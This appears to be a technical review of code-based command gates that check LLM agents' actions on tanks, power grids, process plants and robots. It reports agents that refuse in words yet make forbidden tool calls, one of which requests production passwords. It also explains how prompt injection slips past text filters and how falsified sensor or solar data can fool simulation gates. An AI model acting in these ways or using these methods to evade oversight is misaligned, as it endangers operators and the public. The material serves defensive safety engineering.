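| Model | Pairs solved: text only | Pairs solved: with rules | Pairs solved: with rules and state | Unsafe cases allowed, with state (of 33) | Safe cases denied, with state (of 17) |
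|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The model solved three pairs without the state by luck, since it received the same prompt for both cases and its answers varied between repeats. With the state, Llama allowed only one unsafe case, as few as the best model, but only because it denied nearly everything.

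Taukoor and colleagues then swapped the two states within each pair, which reverses the correct answers. In the table's order, the models got both reversed answers right in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs. So the better models were responding to the values, not just to the presence of a list of readings.

A short program that directly applied the rules solved all 15 pairs, as it was almost certain to, because the same rules had defined the correct answers. Its score confirms that the rules and the state contain enough information to decide, but not that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

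The test is small, its states are clean and complete, and the largest model tested has only 24 billion parameters. A leading model might well solve all 15 pairs when given the state. Even then, there would be little reason to let the model make the final decision, because a line of code can compare the level with 30 percent.

The rules alone helped with commands whose validity doesn't depend on the machine's state. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 commands with out-of-range values when given only the text and 32 when also given the rules, while a range check in code would have caught all 35.

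Taukoor and colleagues also tested two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3, without giving them the rules or the machine's state. Llama Guard flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depends on an interlock. Granite Guardian flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. That is a larger share, so the 12 flags don't show that it can recognise a dangerous state. It flagged 85 of 87 requests to bypass a protection, where the danger is in the wording.

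### Showing the state or enforcing the rule

A weaker conclusion from these results is that a designer could put the machine state in the agent's prompt and omit the gate. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this idea on office projects. Their agent had to carry out the steps of a purchase in the right order when the user asked for them, without repeating a finished step if the user mentioned it again.

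Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B completed 38 percent of the projects without an error. Adding an accurate checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps, updated every turn, raised this to 55 percent. Adding a software-generated statement of what the checklist implied for the current request raised it to 84 percent, and adding a gate that rejected any action that conflicted with the state raised it to 98 percent. In one example, the model repeated a step after its output acknowledged that the checklist showed the step as done.

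The gate's advantage over the instructions shrank when the model reasoned before each turn, and was no longer significant. In another test, a gate had to judge from free text whether it was time for an action. It often judged wrongly, and a smaller model did worse with this gate than with the plain conversation. This is a good reason to restrict a gate's rules to things it can measure, such as the tank's level, and to exclude judgments such as "the batch looks ready".

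Blocking can also help an agent finish its work. Zhang and colleagues added a gate to a standard test in which agents handle airline bookings under a written policy, and Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39 to 54 percent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains such gains by noting that a forbidden action can corrupt a database and leave the agent unable to complete the task. The same could happen at the tank, where wrongly opening the valve even once can dilute a batch beyond repair.

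### What else a gate may need to know

The tank's rules check whether the equipment is ready for a command. In a larger plant, a command can be wrong even when the equipment is ready for it, either because nobody has confirmed the fault it is meant to fix or because the agent has no authority to give it.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a series of checks. The agent must submit an action record with each proposal, stating the action, the suspected fault, the evidence, the steps already carried out and a way to recover. Code compares the record with a plant profile written by engineers.

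| Check | What the code examines | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether the record is complete and refers to things that exist | The record names a heater the tank doesn't have |
| Evidence | Whether valid, current data support the proposal | The agent cites a log entry instead of the temperature reading |
| Hazard | Whether the record addresses the relevant danger | A heating proposal doesn't mention running dry |
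| Authority and procedure | Whether this agent may take this action now, after the required steps | The agent wants to heat during maintenance |
| Physical consequence | Whether the predicted outcome stays within safe limits | The batch would boil within half an hour |

A proposal must pass all of these checks. Under a system that added up points, a persuasive diagnosis could make up for a missing authorisation.

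Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority. At the lowest, the agent may only advise. At the next, it may propose limited actions for a person to approve. At the highest, it may act by itself within a fixed set of commands and limits. The agent can lose authority during an incident, for example when sensors become unreliable, but it can't gain authority by arguing that the situation demands it. The framework also treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so calling an operator when the evidence is poor doesn't count as a failure.

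ADMITBench is a framework for evaluating proposals and includes no results for any model. Vyas and Mercangöz, who also worked on ADMITBench, used its checks as a live gate in their simulated chemical plant. They ran 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which end in a shutdown if nobody intervenes. The table shows how many ended in a shutdown with an agent in charge. For the ADMITBench column, they left out the check on physical consequences, which needs a simulation.

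| Model | No gate | Second LLM as judge | ADMITBench checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 |

Only Llama's improvement is large, and blocking can't explain all of it. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without the checks but started the standby pump promptly with them, which blocking commands alone couldn't have caused. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form and the error messages helped the model produce a usable command. Each scenario ran only once per setup, so differences of one or two shutdowns could be due to chance.

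A separate test used 20 proposals that should all have failed. The checks stopped 12. Of these, four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six were requests for emergency measures without the required evidence, and two omitted steps of a procedure. The other eight passed, so the checks are far from complete, even on cases their developers chose.

The action record is also weak because the agent fills it in. Vyas and Mercangöz address this problem for evidence by keeping a separate ledger of measurements and alarms. The agent must cite entries in that ledger, and its own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. The same principle makes sense for procedures. If the agent reports that the mixer has run for two minutes, the gate should check its own record of the mixer instead of relying on the report.

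### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's statements about its own actions are even less reliable than its reports about the equipment. Huang and colleagues warned that a model controlling a robot may refuse a request in words and still generate the commands, and the same is true of software agents. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and computer infrastructure, and tried to persuade them to take forbidden actions. They used fixed code to detect forbidden tool calls and text patterns to detect refusals in the model's final message.

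In 17,420 runs, all six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in the message that followed. Even when the prompt told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, this happened 219 times, or in about 5 percent of the attack runs with that prompt. It was far more common when the prompt encouraged the use of tools. GPT-5.2 then also made a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals (79 percent), compared with 7 percent of refusals for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

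Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, so a model could have made the call first and apologized for it afterwards. The apology matters for judging the model, but it makes no difference to the tank, because the valve is already open.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran the same requests separately in ordinary chat and with tools. With tools, five open models made unsafe calls on 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. Command R 7B, which had the lowest rate, seldom called tools, but every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

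Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked inside models for the reason they sometimes judge correctly that an action should be blocked but still prefer to take it. Altering a model's internal activity to push its judgement strongly towards "block" shifted its choice of action only 1 to 4 percent as much as an alteration aimed directly at that choice. If this holds more widely, teaching a model to recognise dangerous commands may do little to stop it from issuing them.

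A gate should therefore base its decision on the tool call and ignore any text that comes with it. A monitor that checks only the conversation would have recorded GPT-5.2's 211 cases as successful refusals.

A gate that blocks forbidden calls in code doesn't seem to make models more careful. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable difference in how often models attempted these calls with and without the gate, although their test could have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points. In one run with the gate, Claude recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help, but then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and asked for four production passwords and keys. The gate blocked the requests, but without it the model would have received all four.

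## Simulating a command before releasing it

The tank's valve rule already contains a small prediction, since its limit of 85 percent leaves room for one full filling. The prediction is easy because the valve affects only one tank. In a power grid, one command changes the flow in many lines at once, and the size of each change depends on which other lines are in service and how much power people are using. A gate for a grid therefore has to use a plant model to make a new prediction for every command.

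### How opening one line overloads another

Suppose a power station supplies a city with 300 megawatts (MW) through three parallel lines, A, B and C. The power divides among the lines in proportion to how easily each one carries it. A and B each carry it twice as easily as C, so A and B carry 120 MW each and C carries 60 MW.

| Line | Limit | Flow now | Flow after A opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 MW | 120 MW | 0 |
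| B | 230 MW | 120 MW | 200 MW |
| C | 80 MW | 60 MW | 100 MW |

An agent proposes to open (disconnect) line A so that a crew can repair it. The command is well formed and names a real line, and A can't exceed its limit because it will carry nothing. But C would have to carry 100 MW, and its limit is 80 MW. If a protective relay then disconnected C, all 300 MW would go through B, which would also trip, and the city would lose power.

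A rule that checks total capacity would miss this too. B and C together can carry 310 MW, which is more than the city uses, but nobody can choose how the power divides between them.

The same command is safe when the city uses 240 MW or less, because C then carries at most 80 MW. An engineer could write that rule as an interlock, but the 240 MW limit is correct only while B and C are both in service. A grid with 20 lines has more than a million combinations of open and closed lines, and each can need different limits.

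Human operators have also changed a large physical system without first calculating the effect. On 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz disconnected a high-voltage line so that a ship could pass down the river Ems. According to the *Final Report* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, the staff assumed without a numerical calculation that the grid would remain secure. The flow on another line rose by more than 600 MW.

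Half an hour later that line was close to tripping, so the dispatchers joined two busbars, the conductors that connect lines inside a substation. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes, but UCTE's later simulation showed that it raised the current by 67. The line tripped at once, other lines tripped in a cascade, and more than 15 million households lost power. Both commands were valid, and experienced people had considered both.

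An LLM's own estimate of the flows would be no safer. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writes correct and incorrect numbers with equal confidence. It proposes that trusted software compute every physical quantity and a separate gate check it. In the paper's test on charging electric cars, an LLM working alone left at least 7.5 times as much demand unmet as an agent that called an optimisation program.

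### TwinGridShield step by step

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a command gate that simulates each command on a copy of the grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, and the gate handles each of its proposals as follows:

1. It converts the proposal into one of four typed commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off part of the load at one bus, or do nothing. A bus is a point where lines, generators and consumers connect. The gate rejects malformed commands at this point.
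2. It takes a read-only snapshot of the grid, with the lines in service, the loads, the generators' output and the equipment limits.
3. It applies the command to the snapshot and calculates the new flows.
4. It tests whether the grid would still be in one piece, whether each line and generator would stay within its limits, and whether the load cuts would stay within one budget for the whole grid and another for critical consumers.
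5. It releases the command if every test passes. Otherwise it does nothing to the grid, returns a list of the limits that the command would break, and refers the matter to a person or a separately certified controller.

An island is a part of the grid that has lost its connection to the rest. It may not generate enough power for its consumers, so a gate has to check for islands as well as overloads.

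Step 3 calculates a DC power flow, which, despite its name, is a simplified model of an alternating-current grid. The model gives each bus a voltage angle *θ*, and the power flow from bus *i* to bus *j* is *b*(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*<sub>j</sub>), where *b* measures how easily the line carries power. The flows into and out of each bus must balance.

In the three-line example, all the lines join the same two buses, so they share one angle difference, *d*. With *b* equal to 2, 2 and 1, the balance is 300 = 5*d*, so *d* is 60 and the flows are 120, 120 and 60. Without line A, the balance is 300 = 3*d*, so *d* is 100 and the flows are 200 and 100. A real grid has many buses, but the equations are still linear and a computer can solve them quickly.

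### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let *x* be the snapshot, *a* the command, and *f*(*x*, *a*) the state that the model predicts. Let *S* be the set of states that pass all the tests in step 4. The notation **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The gate releases the command only when *G* equals 1:

*G*(*x*, *a*) = **1**[*a* is well formed] × **1**[*f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*]

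Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside *S*, on three assumptions:

- Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
- The equipment executes only released commands.
- The model exactly predicts every quantity that the tests use.

The proof is short. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in *S*, the real state equals the predicted one by assumption, and no command can bypass the gate, so every command leaves the real system in *S*.

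Engineers can come close to meeting the two assumptions about routes by keeping credentials and network access away from the agent. But no model of a real grid is exact. A DC power flow leaves out voltage limits, and the measurements, line ratings and switch positions in the snapshot can all be wrong. The guarantee is therefore only about as good as the model, so it is useful to know how quickly protection declines as the model gets worse.

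### Four gates on a 14-bus grid

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small test grid with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The test had 1,000 trials, each with slightly different loads, and half of them simulated an attack on the agent.

A program, not an LLM, chose the commands at random, with an 84 percent probability of picking an unsafe one under attack and 6 percent otherwise. It produced 421 unsafe proposals in the 500 attacked trials. That count reflects the probability set for the experiment and does not measure how often prompt injection works on a real agent.

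| Check | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Schema (names, types and ranges) | 421 |
| Text filter with four markers | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The schema check released everything because every unsafe command in the test was well formed. The text filter missed two of the four styles of simulated attack, disguised instructions and poisoned procedures, because its markers appeared only in the other two, open orders to override the instructions and role-play.

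The gate released no unsafe commands and blocked no safe ones. However, the program that labelled commands as safe or unsafe used the same model, grid data and limits as the gate, so only a programming error could have made the two disagree. Rafy says this result verifies that the code follows its own rule, not that a grid would be safe.

Over all 1,000 trials, the gate rejected 231 line openings, 165 generator changes and 65 load cuts. It reported 330 overloads and 66 islands, and the load cuts accounted for the remaining violations. Only a line opening can create an island, so about half of the overloads must have come from generator changes. An agent can therefore overload a line without switching any line, and rules that covered only line switching would miss these overloads.

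### When the model is wrong

In a separate experiment, the gate kept its original model, but the program that judged the commands used different loads or lower line ratings than the gate's model. The table shows the unsafe-release rate.

| Error in the gate's model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each load wrong by up to this much, in either direction | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every real line rating lower than modelled by this much | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

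The errors in the loads partly cancel. If one district uses 20 percent more power than simulated and a similar one uses 20 percent less, the line that supplies both carries the expected flow. The rating errors can't cancel, because they all set the gate's limits too high. In the three-line grid at 210 MW, opening A puts 70 MW on line C. The gate approves the command because its limit for C is 80 MW, but if the true limit is 64 MW, the line is overloaded.

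The comparison also exaggerates the difference between load errors and rating errors. A load error of "up to 20 percent" averages only 10, while the rating error is the full 20 percent on every line. The effect of the errors depends mostly on whether they are all in the same direction. If every load were 25 percent higher than the gate assumed, for example on an unexpectedly cold evening, the three-line city would use 262.5 MW instead of 210, and line C would be overloaded by the same proportion as with a limit of 64.

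In calculating the 30.09 percent figure, Rafy excluded trials in which the lower ratings had already put the grid over a limit before any command. At 20 percent, that removed 159 of the 1,000 trials.

A rating error of this size is realistic. In 2006, the protection on the overloaded line was set to trip at 3,000 amperes at E.ON Netz's end and at 2,100, or 30 percent lower, at the neighbouring operator's end. E.ON Netz said that its dispatchers didn't know the lower figure, although the neighbour said it had supplied it years earlier. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) had already criticised E.ON Netz for giving no specific attention to the difference. A gate with 3,000 amperes in its database would also have used the wrong limit.

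### What a safety margin costs

An engineer who suspects that the ratings are up to 20 percent too high can have the gate use only 80 percent of each. Line C's limit becomes 64 MW, so the gate lets the crew disconnect A only when the city uses 192 MW or less, instead of 240. If the ratings were right, every block that occurs while the city uses between 192 and 240 MW is a false block.

Rafy didn't measure this, but Qianxue Xia (2026) did, in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, for a local grid with 26 solar installations. Owners ask to feed in more solar power, which raises the voltage. The gate runs a full AC power flow, which includes voltages, and approves a request if the voltage stays within 5 percent of nominal. It also checks whether the measurements are consistent. The table shows the results as the gate's cutoff moves further below the voltage limit.

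| Margin | False-block rate with correct records | Unsafe-release rate, one solar unit recorded on the wrong phase | Unsafe-release rate, one line's impedance 60% higher than recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 42% | 24% |
| 0.5% | 51% | 13% | 0% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A power line usually carries three circuits, called phases. If the records put a solar unit on the wrong phase, the gate predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place. The line's impedance, or how strongly it opposes the current, determines how far the voltage rises.

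The false-block rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Xia deliberately chose safe requests that ended within about 1 percent of the limit. Most ordinary requests would probably end further from it, though solar panel owners do have a reason to ask for as much as the grid can take.

With correct records, the model's typical error in the highest voltage was only 0.08 percent. A 0.5 percent margin is about six times that, so nearly all of it covers mistakes in the records. Correcting the records would be better than rejecting half of the safe requests, although someone has to find the mistakes first. The consistency check found the crudest mistake, a wrongly recorded switch position, and then released no unsafe requests, but it also blocked every safe request until someone corrected the record. These mistakes were all accidental, and an attacker who falsifies measurements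 can defeat the check much more thoroughly.

### Commands that are harmful only in sequence

TwinGridShield checks one command at a time against a single snapshot. Suppose the three-line city uses 210 MW and the agent sends two commands in quick succession, one to open A and one to open B. Either command alone is safe, since C would carry 70 MW. But if the gate checks both against the same snapshot, it releases both, and C has to carry 210 MW, well over its 80 MW limit.

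The gate can prevent this by handling one command at a time and taking a new snapshot after each. The tank's rate limit on the valve also prevents it.

New snapshots don't help when a command is safe now but leaves the grid unable to handle a later rise in demand. If the gate lets the agent open A in the afternoon, when the city uses 210 MW, and demand rises to 300 MW in the evening, C is overloaded. The gate has no new command to block, as when a worker drains the tank during heating.

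Grid operators guard against part of this problem with the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any single element not cause a cascade. At 210 MW, the three-line grid meets this criterion with all lines in service but not after A opens, because losing B would then put all 210 MW on C.

In 2006, just after E.ON Netz disconnected the line over the Ems, the current on the critical line was still below its warning value. A gate that tested only the resulting flows would probably have released the command. UCTE's simulations showed that losing either of two other lines at that point would have tripped the critical one, so a gate with an N-1 test would have blocked the command.

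An N-1 test adds little computing time on a small grid. TwinGridShield took a median of 0.18 milliseconds per command, and 95 percent of its checks finished within 0.44 milliseconds, about as long as the text filter took. Repeating the calculation for the loss of each of 20 lines would take roughly 4 milliseconds. The test takes longer on larger grids, but an LLM usually takes seconds to propose a command.

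The test limits when some commands can be released. In the three-line grid, the crew could disconnect A only when the city used 80 MW or less, so that C could carry everything if B failed. At other times the operator would have to reduce demand, find another source of power or knowingly accept the risk.

### Effects that develop over time

A power flow calculation gives the state the grid will settle into, given the generation the model assumes. That assumption proved wrong in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025. *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (ICS Investigation Expert Panel, 2025) reports that, just before the incident, the operator calculated that one line would be loaded to 98.2 percent of its capacity if a certain larger line failed. This was just within the limit, so the grid counted as secure.

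The larger line did fail, because a cable broke. Within two minutes, a generating unit had lost all its output after a defective relay left a valve stuck, and smaller generators had dropped out too. The line that should have been at 98.2 percent reached 126 percent and later 143. An operator then disconnected it to relieve the overload. Three seconds later, another overloaded connection tripped, and the region's power system collapsed. The country lost 28 percent of its electricity consumption.

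ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), which summarises the final investigation by Europe's grid operators and regulators, also attributes the growing overloads to the unexpected loss of generation. The Czech operator ran a separate simulation of the generators' stability every minute. It had shown no problem at that unit, but this kind of simulation doesn't predict faults such as a stuck valve.

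For process plants, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares rule checks with simulations that step through time. Rule checks need almost no computation and catch commands that name the wrong valve or skip a step. They miss a temperature target that is within range but unreachable because the cooling system is already at full power. A simulation catches this but takes much longer, so the agent has time for fewer attempts.

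The simulation must also include the plant's current fault. A gate that simulated the plant without its leak might have approved the lower drum target that hastened the shutdown in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the simulator receives the current fault and the whole sequence of proposed actions, including when each one starts and how fast it takes effect. Mostly fixed rules then check the entire predicted course, including the final state. This catches sequences that pass through a dangerous state but end safely, which TwinGridShield can't do. It also lets a gate judge as a whole a repair whose first step alone brings only partial improvement.

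Some equipment can be simulated with much less physics. VERID, a laboratory system described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), copies the current state of the workspace and must run each block of commands on the copy before the robots move. It tracks discrete states instead of solving equations of motion, which is enough to find many logistical errors.

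For slow actions, Vyas and colleagues recommend continuing to compare the prediction with the plant after the gate releases the command. If the model predicts that the tank's batch will reach 40 degrees after ten minutes but the sensor then reads 25, the software can stop the heating and call an operator. That difference alone doesn't show whether the heater is weak, the model is wrong or the sensor is giving a false reading.

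## Making sure the check is not fed false readings

Every rule and simulation in a command gate depends on readings. An attacker who can falsify a critical reading can make the gate approve an unsafe command, even if the gate's rules and code are correct.

### A robot that avoids imaginary obstacles

The simulated robot that Dorzhiev attacked with malicious labels also has a laser range sensor. Software sorts the sensor's 360 distance readings into eight directions and describes in words which directions are clear. This description goes into the model's standing instructions. Dorzhiev's text filter checks only what the robot reads on labels or hears, so it does not check the description.

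In the experiment, a program published false scans ten times a second. When the scan showed an obstacle 30 centimetres ahead, the robot turned left. The robot stopped when the scan showed obstacles in all eight directions, and also when it showed a clear path ahead and obstacles in the other seven. Each attack worked in all 30 runs, though Dorzhiev tried them on only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

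The perfect score is unsurprising, because the model had no other information about its surroundings. A conventional program would also turn away from an obstacle 30 centimetres ahead.

The attacker must be able to publish messages on the robot's ROS 2 network, for example through a compromised program on the robot. ROS 2 supports authenticated messaging, which would stop this attack, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often don't use it because the configuration and certificates are so much work.

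Dorzhiev argues that feeding a robot false readings is stealthier than sending speed commands to its motors, which an attacker could do with the same access. A gate that compares each command with the reported surroundings detects no problem, and the log shows what looks like normal obstacle avoidance.

Authentication proves who sent a reading, but not that the reading is true. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes a device in a mobile network that accurately reports a condition it has deliberately caused. At the tank, someone could hold an ice pack against the temperature sensor. The sensor would send a correctly signed reading of 20 degrees while the batch boiled.

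Attackers can also fool a range sensor with light. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a test in which injected laser pulses made the sensor miss a pedestrian 40 metres away. Without protection, every measurement failed. A method that recognises the sensor's own pulses by their strength recovered 73 percent of the measurements, but the developers applied it only to recorded data after the scan.

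### Agreement from a common source

Suppose the tank is empty but its level sensor is stuck at 70 percent. The agent reads 70 and proposes heating, and the gate reads 70 and approves. A simulation that starts from 70 also predicts a safe result. Qianxue Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure. The agent and the gate use the same false data, so their agreement is not evidence of the tank's actual level.

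A second checker doesn't help much if it uses the same data as the first. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested this with agents that run data systems, where unsafe actions include restarting the wrong job. Each action had to pass two checks by small language models. The first check always used the same source as the agent, and they varied the source for the second. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that passed both checks.

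| Second check | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped far more than changing the model, but the independent source must also be right. When every source was out of date, 41.4 percent of unsafe actions passed even with a different model and an independent source. In a separate test on financial tables, the independent source did not help because the small models were too weak to use it.

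Sources that look independent may not be. For example, two displays may read from the same data server. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) therefore proposes tracing each piece of evidence back to what could make it wrong. If one uncontrolled fault could distort two readings in a way that affects the decision, the readings don't count as independent support for that decision.

### How false solar data passed a simulation gate

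Xia also tested several gates against false data on the 123-bus local grid with 26 solar installations. One simulation acted as the true grid, and the gates had no access to its state. They used a second model, which Xia built from the operator's records, and measurements with realistic errors. The 1,654 requests to feed in more solar power were all deliberately close to the voltage limit of 105 percent of nominal. Xia then checked on the true grid whether each approved request would have pushed the voltage above that limit.

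An operator of such a grid has few sensors of its own, so software has to estimate the voltages between them. The software combines the operator's measurements with reports from the solar installations and forecasts of customers' power use. The result, called a state estimate, is the set of values that best fits all the inputs, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

Bad-data detection compares each input with the value the estimate implies and raises an alarm if the differences are too large. This works well when several accurate sensors measure related quantities, because a wrong reading stands out from the others. But the solar reports in Xia's grid can be checked against little except forecasts, which have a typical error of 30 percent. When a report is false, the estimate stays close to it, and most of the discrepancy appears as forecast error.

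For a typical solar installation, a power report that is wrong by 100 kilowatts differs by only about 1 kilowatt from the value the estimate implies, and the alarm depends on that difference.

Xia's attacker controls the reports from all the solar installations, perhaps by breaking into a vendor's cloud service. This is realistic, since a 2025 security study that Xia cites found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors. The attacker also knows the operator's model and measurements, but can't change the operator's own sensors or customers' electricity meters. A program calculates coordinated false reports that lower the estimated voltage while disturbing the alarm as little as possible. In the median case, no reported voltage changed by more than 0.53 percent.

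The simulation gate with bad-data detection approved 95 percent of unsafe requests under this attack, compared with 3 percent when the data were correct.

### Rechecking the claim with independent meters

Xia's alternative gate uses the electricity meters at customers' premises, which report voltage through a separate channel. A request must first pass the simulation gate. The new gate then reads four meters and applies a test to each:

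*y* + Δ*v* ≤ *V*<sub>max</sub> + *τ*

Here *y* is the meter's voltage reading, Δ*v* is the rise the simulation predicts at that meter if the gate approves the request, and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the limit. The tolerance *τ* was zero in the main tests.

In a made-up example, the true voltage is 104.0 percent of nominal, and the request would raise it by 1.3 points, to 105.3. False reports have lowered the estimate to 103.5.

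| | Simulation gate | Independent meter |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage before the change | 103.5 (estimated) | 104.0 (measured) |
| Predicted rise | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Predicted voltage afterwards | 104.8 | 105.3 |
| Verdict at a limit of 105 | Approve | Reject |

The gate follows three design rules:

1. **Check the claim, not the estimate.** A simpler gate would compare the meter with the estimate and raise an alarm if they differ. In the example they differ by only 0.5 points, which ordinary meter error could explain, so this gate might approve the request. The claim that matters is that the voltage will stay below 105, and the meter reading contradicts it directly.
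2. **Keep the attacker's data out of the choice of meters and the predicted rise.** The gate picks the meters where the request should raise the voltage most. If it picked those with the highest predicted voltage, an attacker could lower the estimate at the critical point so that the gate read other meters. When Xia tried that method, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2 to 15 percent. The gate should also calculate the rise from the operator's own settings, not from what the solar installations report.
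3. **Test the prediction on a small scale if the records may be wrong.** The gate first grants half or a quarter of the request and measures how much the voltage rises. If the rise doesn't match the prediction, it rejects the rest. A meter that always reads slightly high or low does no harm here, because only the change matters.

Under the attack, the complete gate approved 3.1 percent of unsafe requests, none of which would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point. It also rejected 22 percent of safe requests when no data were false, mostly because of meter error close to the limit. Without the small-scale test, the gate rejected 56 percent of the safe requests that would have ended within a quarter of a point of the limit, but only 1 percent of those that would have ended at least three-quarters of a point below it.

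The meter test also guarantees a bound on how far an approved request can exceed the limit at a meter, however false the estimate is. If the meter reads 0.3 points too low and the simulation underestimates the rise by 0.1 points, the request can exceed the limit there by at most 0.4 points. The guarantee doesn't cover places without a meter.

### Why the easier remedies did less

An engineer would probably try some cheaper changes first. The table compares them with the gates above.

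| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Reads the solar voltages again and compares them with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Reads the solar voltages again and rechecks the limit | 82% | 18% |
| Compares independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
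| Rechecks the limit with independent meters, then tests on a small scale | 3% | 22% |

A wider margin fails because the attacker can shift the estimate further to get below the new cutoff. If the gate's cutoff drops from 105 to 104.5, the attacker needs to shift the estimate by another half point. Reading the solar installations again fails because the attacker answers the second request with the same false values.

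Testing the meter readings directly caught more unsafe requests than feeding them into the state estimate, even though the estimate then uses all the available information. When Xia set both methods to the same target for rejecting safe requests, the direct test approved 8 percent of unsafe requests and the gate with the improved estimate approved 32 percent. The estimation software gives the four meters about as much weight as the false solar voltages, so in the median case the meters corrected only 16 percent of the attacker's shift.

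Giving the solar data much less weight nearly closed this gap, reducing the figure from 32 percent to about 10 percent. But the engineer has to know in advance which data to distrust. The estimate has an advantage when only a few installations send false data, because accurate data from the others then helps to correct it.

Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals but increases false blocks. Under attack, the complete gate approved 19 percent of unsafe requests with one meter and 0.2 percent with 16. Its false-block rate rose from 11 to 37 percent, because each extra meter is another that could wrongly read too high.

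### Attacks designed for the new gate

Xia designed the first attacks to fool the simulation gate, so the 3.1 percent figure applies to an attacker who hasn't adapted to the meters. When Xia then let the attacker tailor the false data to each gate, 87 percent of unsafe requests passed the complete meter gate.

The gate had independent voltage readings, but it was flawed because it still calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar installations' own reports. Xia changed the calculation to use the operator's settings, which is why the second design rule now requires this. After the repair, 20 percent of unsafe requests still passed. The gate that used the same meters in its estimate approved 78 percent when the attacker adapted to it.

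The independent meters still help a great deal, but 20 percent is a more realistic estimate than 3.1 percent for a capable attacker. The true figure could be higher, because the attacker chose from a fixed set of 18 candidates per case. The approved requests were mostly small violations. Only 1.7 percent of requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a point passed.

These results come from one simulated grid, and they don't depend on who makes the requests (Xia tested LLM agents separately).

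### Honest mistakes in the records

The independent meters also help against honest mistakes in the records, though less than against false solar data. The gate uses those records to determine which phase each meter is on, so a wrong phase label can make it misinterpret the meter's readings.

| Mistake in the records | Unsafe requests approved by the simulation gate | Unsafe requests approved by the complete meter gate |
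|---|---|---|
| Solar installation on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance too low | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage control recorded as on when it is off | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |

The small-scale test matters most for wrong phases. The meters alone reduced unsafe approvals from 42 to 28 percent, and adding the test reduced them to 12 percent. Many of the remaining mistakes passed because the gate had tested only a quarter of the request, which changed the voltage too little to stand out from the meters' random error. A larger test would detect more mistakes but would also be more likely to exceed the limit itself.

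When the phase record was wrong, the gate also rejected 30 percent of safe requests. Xia regards these rejections as correct referrals to an operator, since the gate had detected a real error.

Which readings count as independent depends on what has gone wrong. Reading the solar installations again is almost as useful as reading the meters if the records are wrong but the installations report accurately, but it is useless if an attacker controls the installations' reports.

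### How many false sensors a gate can tolerate

If the tank has one level sensor and it's wrong, the gate can't detect the error from that reading alone. If it has two and they disagree, the gate can tell that one is wrong but not which. If it has three and only one is wrong, the gate can reject that sensor's reading because the other two agree.

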